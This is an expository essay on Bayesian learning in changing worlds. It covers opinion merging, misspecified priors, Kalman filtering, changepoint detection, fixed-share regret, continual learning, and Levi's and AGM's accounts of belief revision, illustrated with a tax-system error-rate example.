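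Forecasts can merge even if the world keeps changing. Suppose two accountants agree that each night there is a 1% chance that the error rate switches between 10% and 30%. One gives a credence of 0.9 to a starting rate of 10%, and the other gives 0.9 to a starting rate of 30%, so they forecast a 12% and a 28% chance that the first answer is wrong. If 5 of the 50 answers they check on the first day are wrong, their forecasts for the next answer that day are 10.0% and 10.5%. They will go on agreeing, but their shared forecast will rise and fall for as long as the rate keeps switching. Merging only requires the forecasts to approach each other, whereas under Doob's theorem a belief converges on a fixed quantity.

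The condition is stricter than it looks, because it covers events that only an infinite record could settle. Suppose a colleague is sure that the error rate is fixed but has no idea what it is. Like the other two, this colleague regards every finite record as possible, but gives probability zero to a rate that switches forever. If the rate keeps switching, it spends half its time at 10% and half at 30%. The colleague's forecast then settles at 20%, while the others' forecasts keep moving between roughly 10% and 30%, so the opinions never merge. Like the constant 0.8 for a right answer discussed earlier, the 20% forecast is calibrated over the whole record but never matches the current rate.

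Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time and two forecasters who start with estimates of 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but dₙ, which covers the entire future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The distance between either forecaster and the coin's true law stays at 1, because their smooth priors give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, which the true law makes certain. For the same reason, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this coin, and the forecasters' agreement with each other follows from a different theorem. Their forecasts of the next toss do approach 65%, and most users of a forecast need only that.

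### A fixed-rate model after the rate changes

The inaccuracy caused by assuming a fixed error rate is easy to calculate. A uniform prior treats all error rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior after e errors in n answers is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + e and 1 + n − e, and its mean is (1 + e)/(2 + n). If 100 of the first 1,000 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 101/1,002, or 10.1%.

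Now suppose the error rate rises to 30%, and 30 of the next 100 answers are wrong. The posterior is Beta(131, 971), so the estimate is 131/1,102, or 11.9%, with a 95% interval of about 10.0% to 13.8%. The current rate is more than 18 standard deviations above the estimate. An interval based on only the last 100 answers would be about 22% to 40%, which is much wider but contains the current rate. The fixed-rate model gives old and new answers equal weight, so the 1,000 old ones outweigh the 100 new ones.

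After m answers at the new rate, the estimate is about (101 + 0.3m)/(1,002 + m). At 50 checked answers a day, it reaches 20% after about 1,000 answers, or 20 days, and 28% after about 9,000 answers, or six months. When the estimate reaches 20%, the interval runs from about 18% to 22% and excludes both the old rate of 10% and the new rate of 30%. A longer history lengthens the delay. After 10,000 answers at 10%, the estimate would need about 10,000 more to reach 20%.

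The accountant has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. If the rate were fixed, 400 errors in 2,000 answers would be strong evidence that it was close to 20%. If the rate stays at 30% from now on, the estimate will eventually approach 30%. But in the earlier record, where the rate alternates between 10% and 30% in blocks that are each ten times as long as the last, the interval narrows with every block while the estimate never settles. The interval is about 11.6% to 12.0% after the third block and about 28.1% to 28.3% after the fourth.

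### When the model leaves out the truth

A posterior can go wrong even in a stable world if the prior excludes the true hypothesis. It then usually concentrates on the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true law. This divergence is how much lower an observation's log probability is, on average, under the hypothesis than under the true law.

The closest hypothesis may not be close to the truth. Suppose an accountant allows only for error rates of 10% and 30%, as in the first example of Bayes' rule, and the true rate is 20%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds on 30% by 3, and each right answer multiplies them by 7/9. In a typical run of five answers, one is wrong, so the odds grow by a factor of 3 × (7/9)⁴, or about 1.1. If the odds start even, they exceed 100 million to one in favor of 30% after 1,000 answers with 200 errors.

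The statistician Robert Berk described in 1966 what happens when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. A coin is fair, but the inquirer considers only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. When heads are ahead by ten, the odds on 75% are 59,049 to one. With probability 1, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the inquirer keeps moving from near certainty in one wrong answer to near certainty in the other. The swings widen with more data. After 10,000 tosses the lead is about 80 on average, so the inquirer is nearly always close to certainty.

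None of this contradicts Lévy's theorem, because the inquirer gave probability zero to a record with heads half the time. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, the obvious remedy, a prior that includes every possible truth, doesn't exist even in theory, and the standard Bayesian account provides no way to revise the initial assumptions when they start to look faulty.

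Convergence can fail when the hypothesis space is very large. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results that David Freedman published in 1963 and 1965. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with right and wrong answers, the posterior converges to the true chances exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the posterior fails to converge for typical priors and typical truths, where "typical" is defined topologically. In 1986 Freedman and Persi Diaconis found failures in a more ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is also unknown. The posterior may not converge to the true value even when that value lies well within the range that the prior covers.

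According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples led many statisticians to conclude that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with unlimited numbers of parameters. Lorraine Schwartz had already published a more useful theorem in 1965, though few took it up at first. Unlike Doob's theorem, hers lets a statistician check a specific case. It guarantees convergence to a particular truth if the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of that truth, however small, and if statistical tests can separate the truth from more distant hypotheses.

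### Belot's charge of pride

In "Bayesian Orgulity" (orgulity is an old word for pride), Belot argues that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of eventually reaching the truth.

No finite record can prove or refute the hypothesis that the tax system will one day make its last error. An inquirer is open-minded about this hypothesis if, after any record, some further run of answers would raise their credence in it above one half and some other run would lower it below one half. An adversary who controlled the answers could push an open-minded inquirer's credence back and forth across one half forever, so it would never converge.

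Suppose two players take turns extending the record, each adding as many answers as they like. The second player can always force a failure by pushing the credence up and then down on every turn. Topologists call a set of records "comeagre" if the second player can always force the record into it, and they regard such sets as large. Yet by Lévy's theorem, the inquirer must give this set of failures probability zero. Belot points out that Bayesians must be as confident of success here as in the far easier problem of estimating a coin's bias.

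Huttegger at first denied that this confidence is a vice. He argued that the hypothesis is about observations, and in the limit the inquirer has made all of them, so convergence is the least we should expect from learning. He was more sympathetic to Belot in a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, which keeps the basic assumptions of probability theory but adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. We can then distinguish hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those that the inquirer expects to stay out of reach. For the latter, convergence fails with a probability that is more than infinitely small, so a Bayesian can be modest about them.

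In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues criticized using topology as a standard for credences. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, the law of large numbers gives probability 1 to the set of records in which the frequency of heads approaches one half, but this set is topologically small. The records in which the frequency keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 form a topologically large set. A rule that gave topologically small sets probability zero would therefore make everyone certain that the frequency will keep swinging between values near 0 and values near 1.

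In the spirit of Peirce, Cisewski and colleagues propose a different test of modesty, which is whether shared evidence can resolve a person's disagreements with others. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is coherent, but can reach agreement only with similar pessimists. Where opinions are too far apart for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to apply, Cisewski and colleagues suggest that each person mix the others' credences into their own, even with a tiny weight. For the accountant who is sure of a fixed error rate, giving 1% credence to coworkers' switching model would be enough for their forecasts to merge if that model is right. But this works only if somebody in the group has thought of switching.

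### Modest credences and deceptive ones

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Cisewski and colleagues refute a claim Belot didn't make. They read Belot as wanting modesty to be permissible, which the theorems forbid. Someone who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to doubt one's own convergence need not expect a fair coin to produce wild swings. Nielsen and Stewart's reading seems fairer, since Belot complains that the theorems rule out a reasonable modesty.

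They endorse Elga's proposal in *Bayesian humility* (2016) to drop countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti had given an independent reason for dropping it. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each ticket must have probability zero although one is sure to win, and countable additivity rules this out. Without countable additivity, Lévy's theorem can fail, and inquirers may give positive probability to never finding the truth.

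In Elga's example, which Cisewski and colleagues describe in terms of drift, an inquirer is certain that a coin's chance of heads will switch once, either from 10% to 90% or from 90% to 10%, but gives every particular date for the switch probability zero. If about 10% of the tosses so far were heads, the inquirer becomes confident that the long-run frequency will be 90%. If the long-run frequency is really 10%, the inquirer grows more confident in the wrong answer. Elga counts this as modesty because the inquirer gave such failures positive probability from the start.

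Cisewski and colleagues object that the inquirer is always sure that the switch is still to come. The failures occur only in records that run past the switch, and the inquirer never expects to see such a record. No evidence could convince the inquirer that the switch had already happened, which makes this prior a very poor choice for someone responsible for detecting drift.

Nielsen and Stewart show that the approach doesn't depend on Elga's example. For any ordinary credence, they construct another that gives the same probability to every event that finitely many observations can settle, but gives probability 1 to every comeagre set, including every comeagre set of failures.

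Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, reply that some of these credences are worse than immodest. They call a credence deceptive when it can converge to certainty in a falsehood, because the inquirer can't distinguish this from certainty in a truth. One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions gives a weight of, say, 0.9 to an ordinary credence and 0.1 to a strange one that assigns probability 1 both to wild swings and to a single record. As soon as the observations depart from that record, the combined credence in wild swings drops to zero and stays there, even if the swings are real. The inquirer started with a 10% credence in being deceived this way, but from then on makes the same decisions as someone who had never considered the possibility. The construction that copies an ordinary credence on all finite events avoids this problem but makes the inquirer certain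 of wild swings from the outset, whatever the data.

The objection is a good one for anyone who wants modesty to influence decisions. In the tax case, suppose the accountant replaced the fixed-rate model with Nielsen and Stewart's modest copy. The two models assign the same probability to every finite record, so after the error rate had risen to 30%, the accountant would still forecast an 11.9% chance that the next answer is wrong. To improve that forecast, the accountant needs a prior that gives positive probability to a change by some definite date.

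## From 1960: models that expect the world to change

A prior can allow for change without specifying when it will happen. Under such a prior, the quantity might move a little after every observation, or have a small probability of jumping after each one. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a general method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, and navigation systems still use it. A learner that uses this method follows Bayes' rule and keeps revising its estimate, however many measurements it has already seen.

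### A level that wanders

Take a hidden level that shifts between observations by a random amount with mean zero and variance 0.01. Each observation is the level plus random noise of variance 1, and both the shifts and the noise follow normal distributions. The Kalman filter represents the current level by a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. Before each observation it adds 0.01 to the variance, because the level may have moved. When the observation y arrives, it moves the mean part of the way towards y:

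K = (P + 0.01) / (P + 0.01 + 1)

new m = m + K(y − m)

new P = (1 − K)(P + 0.01).

Adding 0.01 increases the uncertainty, and the observation reduces it, at first by much more. A filter that starts with no information has a variance of 1 after one observation, 0.127 after ten and 0.099 after twenty. The two effects balance when P² + 0.01P − 0.01 = 0, at a variance of about 0.095. From then on the standard deviation stays at about 0.31, and every new observation gets a weight K of about 0.095, however many came before it.

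A model that assumes a fixed level never adds the 0.01, so its variance after n observations is 1/n, which gives a standard deviation of 0.032 after 1,000 observations. But if the level has been shifting, the average of those observations typically misses the current level by about 1.8, because most of them were taken long ago, when the level was different. The model's 95% interval then contains the current level only about 3% of the time. The accountant's fixed-rate posterior failed in the same way. The filter's 95% interval extends about 0.6 either way and contains the current level 95% of the time, if its assumptions about the shifts and the noise are right.

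Even if we ask only where the level was at observation 500, waiting for more data doesn't settle the question. The next few observations help, because the level can't have moved far in a few steps, and they lower the standard deviation for that moment from 0.31 to about 0.22. Observations from much later add almost nothing, so even an infinite record would leave it at about 0.22. Doob's theorem doesn't help here, because it requires endless data about one fixed quantity, and the level stays in each position for only one observation.

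The filter's performance also depends on the assumed size of the shifts. If the assumed variance is 0.0001, a hundredth of the real one, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.10, but its typical error is 0.71 and its 95% interval covers the level only about 22% of the time. If the assumed variance is 1, a hundred times too large, the typical error is almost as bad, at 0.67, but the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.79, so the interval covers the level about 98% of the time. Both mistakes more than double the typical error, but only underestimating the variance makes the filter badly overconfident.

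### Discounting old data

Once the filter's variance has levelled off, the latest observation has a weight of 0.095, the one before it 0.086, the one before that 0.078, and so on. The filter is then a weighted average that discounts older data by about 9.5% per step. Developers can also discount older data directly, without modelling how the world changes.

For the tax system, the accountants could keep a count of answers and a count of errors, and multiply both by 0.99 before adding each new result. The count of answers levels off at 100, so the estimate never uses more than 100 answers' worth of evidence. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the estimate typically reaches 20% after about 70 answers and 28% after about 230. The fixed-rate model, with 1,000 old answers behind it, needed about 1,000 and 9,000 new answers to reach the same levels. But if the error rate stays at 10%, the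 standard error of the discounted estimate levels off at about 2.1 percentage points, whereas that of a plain average falls to 0.3 points after 10,000 answers.

A cruder method is to drop old data once it reaches a certain age. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a company that forecasts electricity prices by training a new neural network every month on the last twelve months of data. They call this approach common but wasteful, because each new network starts from scratch.

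When a level wanders but tends to return to its average, a simple rule can do as well as the Kalman filter in the long run. The rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each observation, and it matches the filter only if the fraction is right. The slower the level moves, the smaller the best fraction. A system can also learn the fraction from its errors. An algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1992 raises the fraction when successive errors point the same way, which suggests that the estimate is lagging, and lowers it when they point in opposite directions.

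How much old data is worth keeping depends on how long conditions last. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compared training on everything seen so far with starting afresh whenever the task changes. Old data can give the learner a head start on a new task, but data that conflict with the task also bias the final result. If the task lasts beyond a critical time, the harm from this bias outweighs the benefit of the head start. Under controlled drift, training on a window of recent tasks worked better than either method.

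### Working out when the last jump happened

Discounting works well when a level drifts, but it keeps too much old data after a sudden jump and discards data that are still useful in a calm period. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), Adams and MacKay treat the time since the last jump, which they call the run length, as unknown and keep a credence for each possible value. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu worked out the same calculation independently.

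For each possible run length, the method stores a summary of the data since the jump, which in the tax case is the number of answers and errors. When an accountant checks another answer, the method multiplies the credence in each run length by the probability of the result under that run length. It then splits each product between the run continuing and a new run starting now. If the assumed chance of a jump is 1% per answer, 99% goes to the first and 1% to the second. Finally, it rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. The forecast for the next answer is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by these credences.

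Suppose the method gives full credence to a current run of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, and treats all error rates as equally likely after a jump. If the next three answers are wrong, the credence that the old run is still going falls to 0.99, then 0.94, then 0.72, and the forecast chance of another error rises from 10% to 28%. The fixed-rate model's forecast would have risen only from 10.1% to 10.3%. If the fourth answer is right, the credence in the old run recovers to 0.89. Unlike a drift alarm, the method never has to signal a jump, because its forecast already allows for both possibilities.

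Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero where the drill entered a new layer of rock, and the method's error bars widened immediately afterwards. A calibrated system should do this, because the old measurements are little help in predicting the new layer. The list of possible run lengths grows by one with every observation, but the method can drop the least likely ones with little loss.

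The user still has to choose how likely a jump is. *BLAST* (2025), which extends the method to images, calls a constant chance a natural choice when nobody knows how changes arise, but advises using any knowledge available. For example, new tax rules often take effect on 1 January, so the firm should assume a higher chance of a jump on that day than on a day in mid-March.

### Fixed share and regret

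This form of changepoint detection assumes that the rate after a jump is unrelated to earlier rates. If a court restored the old deduction and the error rate returned to 10%, the method would have to estimate the 10% from scratch. The fixed-share algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, instead keeps a list of predictors, any of which may become the best again.

The accountant from earlier considers only two hypotheses, error rates of 10% and 30%. A static learner only conditionalizes on the answers. After 1,000 answers with 100 errors, the odds are more than 10⁵⁰ to one in favor of 10%. If the rate then rises to 30%, the learner needs about 757 more answers to return to even odds, which takes more than two weeks at 50 checks a day. If the rate rose after 10,000 answers at 10%, the learner would need about 7,570.

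Fixed share adds a step after each update, moving a small share of each hypothesis's credence to the others. With a share of 1%, a credence w becomes 0.99w + 0.01(1 − w). Conditionalization gives exactly the same result if the true hypothesis has a 1% chance of switching after each answer. No credence can fall below 0.01, so the odds never exceed 99 to one. About 30 answers at the new rate are typically enough to bring those odds to even, and the learner usually starts from lower odds and needs fewer.

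This speed reduces accuracy in calm periods. While the true error rate stays at 10%, a long run of right answers lowers the learner's credence that the rate is 30% only to about 4%. Three wrong answers in a row, which happen by luck roughly once in 1,000 answers, then raise that credence to 57%. Over a long calm period, the learner's forecast error rate averages about 13%, which is three points too high. Its Brier score is only slightly worse, about 0.092 instead of 0.090.

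Herbster and Warmuth measured success by regret, the difference between a learner's total penalty and that of some standard of comparison. Researchers often compare the learner with the best single predictor in hindsight. When the best predictor changes over time, a more demanding standard is the best sequence of predictors that changes at most k times:

regret = learner's total penalty − lowest total penalty of any sequence with at most k changes.

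Let the penalty for each answer be −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With a 1% share, the learner's prior gives any particular sequence of the two hypotheses with k switches in T answers a probability of ½ × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. The probability that the learner gives to the whole record is at least this number times the probability that the sequence gives to it. Taking logarithms,

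regret ≤ ln 2 + k ln 100 + (T − 1 − k) × 0.01005.

Every switch therefore adds about 4.6 to the bound, and every answer without a switch adds at most about 0.01. For 1,000 answers at 10% followed by 1,000 at 30%, the bound is 25.4, while the static learner's regret on a typical record of this kind is about 117. The bound holds for any record, even if the process that produced it was nothing like a 1% chance of switching after each answer. But it doesn't guarantee that regret per answer will approach zero. If the best hypothesis switches after 1% of answers, the bound stays at about 0.056 per answer, however long the record gets.

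Guessing the switching rate wrong does the most damage when the guess is too high. With a share of 20%, credences stay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the forecast error rate stays between 14% and 26%, never close to either true rate. With a share of 50%, the learner forecasts 20% every time, whatever the evidence. If the share is only one in 100,000, recovery from the most extreme odds takes about 75 answers instead of 30, and the bound for the same 2,000 answers falls to 12.2. Recovery time grows only logarithmically as the share shrinks, so a small share is a precaution with little downside where changes are rare. But if the rate changed every 20 answers, a recovery time of 75 answers would be far too long. No share helps if the true rate moves to 50%, because that isn't one of the rates the learner considers.

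### Tracking in a world that stays the same

A learner may have to keep adapting even when the world doesn't change, because it can't store everything worth knowing. In 2007, Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can beat every converging algorithm on a problem whose rules never change.

Koop's (2008) master's thesis, *Investigating Experience*, describes the experiment in detail. An agent wanders at random around a ring of twenty positions, ten black and ten white. On some steps it looks at the color of its position, and before each look it states a probability of seeing black. It can't sense where it is, and it can store only one adjustable number. A converging learner settles on a probability of 0.5, since the agent spends half its time on each color, and has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69. A tracking learner changes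 its number sharply after each look, which helps because an agent on black will probably still be on black a moment later. The best tracking learner had a penalty of 0.10 when the agent looked on 80% of its steps, 0.24 when it looked on half, and 0.45 when it looked on a fifth. Adjusting too sharply made the tracking learner worse than the converging one.

When observations were rare, letting the number fade back towards a prediction of 0.5 between them also helped. The Kalman filter does something similar when it adds variance before each observation, because old evidence is less informative about the present.

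Koop reports a second test, on the board game Go, played on a five-by-five board. A converging program learned the value of patterns of stones from 250,000 games against itself. A tracking program started each game knowing nothing, and before every move it played 10,000 practice games from the current position. The tracking program won 62.5% of the games when both used the simplest patterns, and 86.5% when both used the richest, with less than half the computing time. A stone in the center is usually valuable, but in one position only a move near the corner wins. The converging program played in the center, while the tracking program found the winning move.

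The comparison involves more than memory, because practicing from the current position is also a way of looking ahead. The best program also keeps its general knowledge. David Silver tested three versions on a nine-by-nine board against an established program at its weakest level. The version with only long-term memory won 5% of its games, the version with only short-term memory won 18%, and the version with both won 32%.

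### What it means never to stop learning

The tracking learner on the ring follows the same rule for adjusting its number from beginning to end. Its prediction keeps changing, but the rule doesn't, so we could say either that it never stops learning or that it never learns anything new. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this ambiguity by making the definition depend on a choice of description. (Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error.)

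Abel and colleagues start their definition from a basis, a set of simpler agents. For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for every possible setting of the weights. They prove that any agent behaves as if it were searching through some basis, switching from one member to another as experience comes in. An agent has stopped searching, relative to a basis, if after some possible history it behaves like a single member forever. A continual learning agent never stops, whatever possible history it has. A problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

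Whether an agent ever stops searching depends on the choice of basis. Suppose a forecaster ignores all data for a month and from then on forecasts yesterday's error rate. If the basis contains only constant forecasts, such as "always 10%", and the rate keeps changing, the forecaster never stops searching. If the basis also contains the policy "repeat yesterday's rate", it stops after a month. Abel and colleagues accept this, and point out that every agent has infinitely many such descriptions. A firm therefore can't use the definition to determine whether its tax system has finished learning until someone has decided which changes count as learning.

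Kumar and colleagues avoid the choice by asking for the highest average reward over an endless future, given a limit on computation per step. Such a limit usually restricts how much of the past the agent can keep. Even a running average of coin tosses needs more and more memory, because the number of possible averages grows with every toss. They prove that the error due to limited memory equals the amount of information about the next outcome that is in the history but not in the agent's memory. The agent once had some of this information and dropped it, and it never took in the rest. Forgetting something that will never matter again adds no error, so an agent with limited memory should often overwrite old facts with new ones.

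A world can thus look unstable to a small agent and stable to a larger one. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, call a world non-stationary for an agent if new observations always contain information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. They point out that such an agent does not always need to keep learning. If all parts of the history are equally informative about the future, as with tosses of a coin whose bias never changes, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing an old observation with a new one. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to keep learning only when some information is more useful now than it will be later, such as the last color seen on the ring.

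### Whether more capacity removes the reason

Khurram Javed and Sutton coined the term "big world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent can't learn a perfect fixed solution and does better by continually adapting an approximate one. If this is right, the second reason for tracking will remain however large systems become.

On the ring, an agent with a little more capacity could keep a probability for each of the twenty positions, learn the layout once, and then only compute where it probably was. Its estimate of its position would keep changing, but it would have nothing left to learn about the world. In Go, however, richer patterns increased the tracking program's advantage, which Koop found slightly surprising. Even so, a program with perfect knowledge of five-by-five Go would gain nothing from tracking, because the first player can always win.

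Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a test world for continual learning should never run out in this way. They set two criteria. First, the smallest achievable error should shrink as a power of the agent's capacity, so that each doubling of capacity might, for example, halve the error. Second, the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. The first criterion copies a pattern in large language models, whose errors have fallen roughly as a power of the computation used. Their example is a row of black and white cells that change color by a simple rule, of which the agent sees only a part. The row is infinite in theory, but in the experiment it had 32 cells, 16 of them visible. Doubling the size of the network roughly halved the error on the longest forecasts. As the paper acknowledges, an agent with enough memory could work out the whole row, so the experiment imitates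 a big world only for small networks.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this escape. They model the agent as a finite part of an infinite computation that also runs its environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent, however large the agent is. A pattern of cells can similarly act as a small computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by simple rules.

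Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent a goal called interactivity. It is high when the agent's future behavior would take a long computer program to describe from scratch, but only a short one given its past behavior. Because nobody can compute such program lengths in general, their algorithm compares the prediction errors of two versions of the agent, one whose predictions stay frozen and one that keeps learning. The score is how much learning reduces the error. They prove that an agent seeking the highest score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

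In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, with no outside world. Deep networks with only linear layers kept up a high score by producing wave-like sequences of actions that slowly changed. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. Networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

The proof covers agents of every size, but it depends largely on the agent's goal. An agent that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy, so by definition it scores zero. The agent is also rewarded for seeking out experiences that it can't yet predict. A tax system's goal is instead to give right answers with accurate probabilities. If the rules and the customers stayed the same, a large enough system could stop learning and still do this well. The theorem doesn't rule out that size would help such a system,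 and the big world hypothesis remains a conjecture about the actual world.

More capacity does much less to remove the first reason, that the world changes. The Kalman filter already makes the best possible use of every observation, so extra memory can't bring its standard deviation below 0.31. Kumar and colleagues proved, in their own example of a wandering level, that the best step size doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so a larger agent should adapt just as fast as a smaller one. Lanzillota and colleagues observe that an agent with unlimited computing power could retain all past information and still adapt. With such an agent, the firm could keep every old answer about home offices in case the old rule came back, but it would still have to check new answers after each change in the law.

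## From 1980: belief revision without a final state of inquiry

Every learner in the preceding section takes something for granted. The Kalman filter never revises the variance it assumes for the shifts, and the accountant with two hypotheses is certain that the error rate is either 10% or 30%. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher in Peirce's tradition, called such settled propositions full beliefs. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and later work, he asked how someone can be certain of a proposition today and still have good reason to give it up tomorrow.

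People who fully believe something see no serious possibility that it is false. Levi's *Messianic vs Myopic Realism* (1985) uses nuclear power as an example. Supporters and opponents agree that certain reactors won't explode like atom bombs, because the design and the laws of physics rule it out. But they can't rule out a core meltdown, and estimates of its frequency ranged from once in a million years to once in a thousand. Someone deciding whether to build one of these reactors has to consider the risk of a meltdown but can ignore an atomic explosion.

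Levi didn't ask where full beliefs come from. In *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge* (1984), he wrote that our interesting beliefs are "born on the wrong side of the blanket", and that we need to justify changes in our beliefs but not the beliefs we are using as premises.

### The argument against Peirce

Levi thought that Peirce couldn't explain how we could ever have a reason to drop a belief. Olsson (2006) reconstructs Levi's argument in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*.

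1. Inquirers are certain that all their present full beliefs are true.
2. Their aim is the complete true account that inquiry would reach in the end.
3. As they see it, that account contains everything they now fully believe.
4. If they give up a full belief, they may never regain it, and may even end up believing the opposite. They see no chance of removing an error, so nothing offsets this risk.
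5. They can therefore justify adding beliefs, but never giving one up.

Peirce accepted the first two steps, but he also held that any belief may need correcting, which contradicts the conclusion.

Levi rejected the second step, which he called messianic realism. On his own view, secular or myopic realism, inquirers should care about avoiding error only in the next change of belief. Dropping a belief adds no new one, so it can't introduce an error at that step and loses only information. Levi allowed inquirers to look many steps ahead when seeking information, so they may drop a belief now to make room for a more informative theory later. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) amends William James's advice to seek truth and avoid error, replacing truth with information.

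Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes two occasions for dropping a belief. The first is a contradiction, which may arise when inquirers have committed themselves in advance to accepting whatever a reliable source, such as their own eyesight, reports, and a report conflicts with something they were certain of. They can drop the old belief, drop the new one or suspend judgment on both. According to Gava's *Isaac Levi, Pragmatism and Inquiry*, Levi's rule is to choose the option that minimizes the loss of valuable information, and to suspend judgment if the losses are equal. The second occasion is a disagreement with someone whose opinion the inquirer respects. Both can retreat to a neutral position and settle the question with a new experiment.

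The second case shows a drawback of the remedy. Suppose an inquirer is certain of a claim, and the experiment has a 5% chance of misleading people who start from the neutral position. Before retreating, the inquirer foresees a 5% chance of ending up with a falsehood and no chance of correcting one. Levi's rule is to ignore that 5%, because the error would come two steps later. People who foresee an error normally take it into account whenever it would come, so the rule needs a better defense than that it helps escape step 5.

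### Certainty without permanence

Levi's position depends on separating infallibility from incorrigibility, which Hansson, in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*, defines as maximum certainty and permanent certainty. Someone can be maximally certain of a belief while expecting that new evidence might one day make them abandon it.

The usual reason for doubting our present beliefs is that people have often been wrong. Levi replied that we can only call past beliefs false by relying on present ones, and that we have no principle for trusting the present beliefs we rely on while doubting the others. This reply is less convincing when there is a record of the errors. Suppose the firm treated 100 tax rules as settled last year and 5 turned out to be wrong. If this year's rules are similar, a credence of 1 in each is not calibrated. Its expected Brier score is 0.05, against 0.0475 for a credence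 of 0.95, and its expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. Levi could answer that full beliefs serve a different purpose, to fix the range of possibilities that credences cover. Computing a credence does require fixing some range, but this doesn't show that the firm should fix it by assuming all 100 tax rules are correct.

Israel Scheffler objected to Levi's use of "infallible" because it makes every quest for certainty succeed. In *Response To Scheffler*, Levi (1983) reports Scheffler's advice to drop the "misleading terminology" and rejoin the fallibilists, but he does not take it. Much of this dispute is about words, because many fallibilists mean only that any belief may need correcting, which Levi accepted.

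Misak, in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, argues that Levi's criticisms don't apply to Peirce and that the two agree on the fundamentals. In later work she distinguished beliefs that we don't in fact doubt from beliefs that we could know to be final. Peirce allowed the first kind but not the second, because the final opinion "does not glow in the dark". Boyd, in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, finds this unstable, because if the bare possibility of error is no reason to doubt a belief, it is unclear why it should be a reason to doubt that we know it.

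Gava makes a simpler objection: someone who meets surprising evidence is no longer certain of the old belief, so giving it up no longer looks like throwing away a truth. This seems right for surprises, because the evidence has already weakened the certainty that step 1 assumes. Levi's argument still applies when nothing has weakened that certainty, as when an inquirer agrees to hear a rival they are sure is wrong.

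### Expansion, contraction and revision

Levi's work left open the technical question of how much else has to change when a person gives up a belief. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the standard theory, known by their initials as AGM, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, and it has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent.

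Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Revision takes two steps, which the Levi identity combines:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

Here p is "the bird is not white". The contraction removes "the bird is white" by giving up at least one of the four entries, and the expansion then adds p. Logic doesn't determine which entry to give up or how much of a rejected generalization to keep, for example "all European swans except this one are white".

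AGM therefore needs a ranking. The contraction method in the 1985 paper starts with every set of beliefs that could remain after removing just enough to stop implying the unwanted sentence. It selects the best of these sets and keeps only the beliefs they share. If dropping the swan rule and dropping "the bird is a swan" tie for best, both are dropped. Gärdenfors later ranked beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry, with the least entrenched given up first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that, on this view, general laws should usually be kept over single facts because they explain more.

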